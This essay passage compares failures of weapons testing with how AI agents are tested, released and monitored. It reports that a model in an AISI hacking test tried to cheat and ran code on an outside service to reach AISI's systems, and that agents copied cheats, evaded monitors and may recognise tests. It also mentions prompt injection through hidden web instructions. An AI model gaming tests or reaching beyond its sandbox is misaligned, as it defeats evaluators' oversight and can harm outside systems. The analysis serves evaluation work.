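The easiest remedy is to state a system's operating limits. If the Uran-9's makers had advertised a control range of 300 metres among buildings, the results of the trial in Syria would not have been surprising. For an agent, the stated limits would cover its role, its tools and the kinds of task it has passed. Putting them only in the user manual does little good, because an agent may stay confident in unfamiliar conditions, as the Air Force's target-recognition program did. Limits are much more useful when a separate program enforces them.

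Most of the figures above on real use come from OpenAI or Anthropic and concern their own products, a conflict of interest that outside testers would reduce. AISI is a partial equivalent of the Pentagon's independent test office, but outsiders usually lack the records of real use that made OpenAI's replay possible. OpenAI therefore tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were weaker but still informative, so outsiders could make some use of the method.

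Independent testers can still build faulty tests. AISI once misconfigured a hacking challenge, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. AISI probably learned more about the model from this mistake than it would have from a working challenge.

The weapons cases support testing under hostile conditions more strongly than any other remedy, because so many drones failed under jamming they had not faced on the test range. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to jamming is a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or document that the agent reads while working. A contest with an opposing side, like the second of the Pentagon's drone contests, would find more of these weaknesses than a fixed list of attacks, because the opponents can adapt.

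As with jamming, a realistic test can harm people outside the test, and the internet access AISI gave its test agent allowed it to do this. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its work about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These measures make tests safer but may also make it easier for agents to recognise that they are being tested.

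Staged release gives a new agent to a few users first and widens access if it behaves well. Germany's drone contracts work in a similar way. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks in the first stage without a serious failure, its serious failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That could still mean 3,000 serious failures in ten million tasks, so each stage can justify only a limited expansion. The method also assumes that early users resemble later ones and that the first serious failure will be recoverable.

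Monitoring agents in use could provide a full count of attempts and failures, which combat records mostly lack. Developers can log every step an agent takes, and they often have a second AI model check the agent's actions and reasoning for problems. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. AISI's pre-release tests also suggest that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. Monitoring can also fail to stop the cheating it detects, as when Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat but other agents copied them anyway.

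Evidence should also have an expiry date. A gunner in 2023 could not have learned from the report on Excalibur's 2014 test when to stop relying on it. Helmer and colleagues say that systems must be tested again when the context of use changes, in the theatre of war if necessary. A new model, a new tool or a long period of accumulated memory could each be a reason to retest an agent.

An agent can change without an update, so retesting only on set dates or after listed updates can miss changes. Richard and colleagues describe a method that could detect them. The operator keeps a frozen copy of the version that passed and occasionally gives it and the current version the same sample of real inputs. If their behaviour has diverged, the old evidence no longer applies. Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a new test, and the researchers call this a primary unresolved issue. They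 also want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty, who would be responsible for acting when the evidence expires.

### The case against overreading weapons failures

Many of the weapons failures, such as broken rotors and clogged tracks, have no counterpart in software. Drone failures in Ukraine came mostly from hardware faults and Russian jamming, so their rate is a poor predictor of how often office agents will fail.

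Most agents also work for people who want them to succeed. A bookkeeping agent may receive a fraudulent invoice, but it doesn't face an army that studies it and changes tactics within weeks. For ordinary uses, the gap between tests and reality could be much smaller than it was for the HX-2. Agents could even perform better in real use than in tests, as the six models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison did.

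The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because a drone that performs about as well as its trials predicted gets little coverage. Estimating how often tests mislead in general would also require a count of the systems whose field performance matched their test results.

The later records of the HX-2 and terminal guidance suggest that some of the failures were also temporary. AI agents have improved even faster, and developers can update every copy of an agent at once, although an update that fixes one fault can also introduce another in every copy.

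Many of these systems never had a demanding test. The Uran-9 apparently went to Syria without one, and Russia adopted the vehicle even after the trial there went badly. Such cases are a reason to test agents harder and act on the results, and they don't show that testing is useless. Excalibur is the more worrying precedent for agents because its test was independent and realistic for its time, but conditions changed afterwards.
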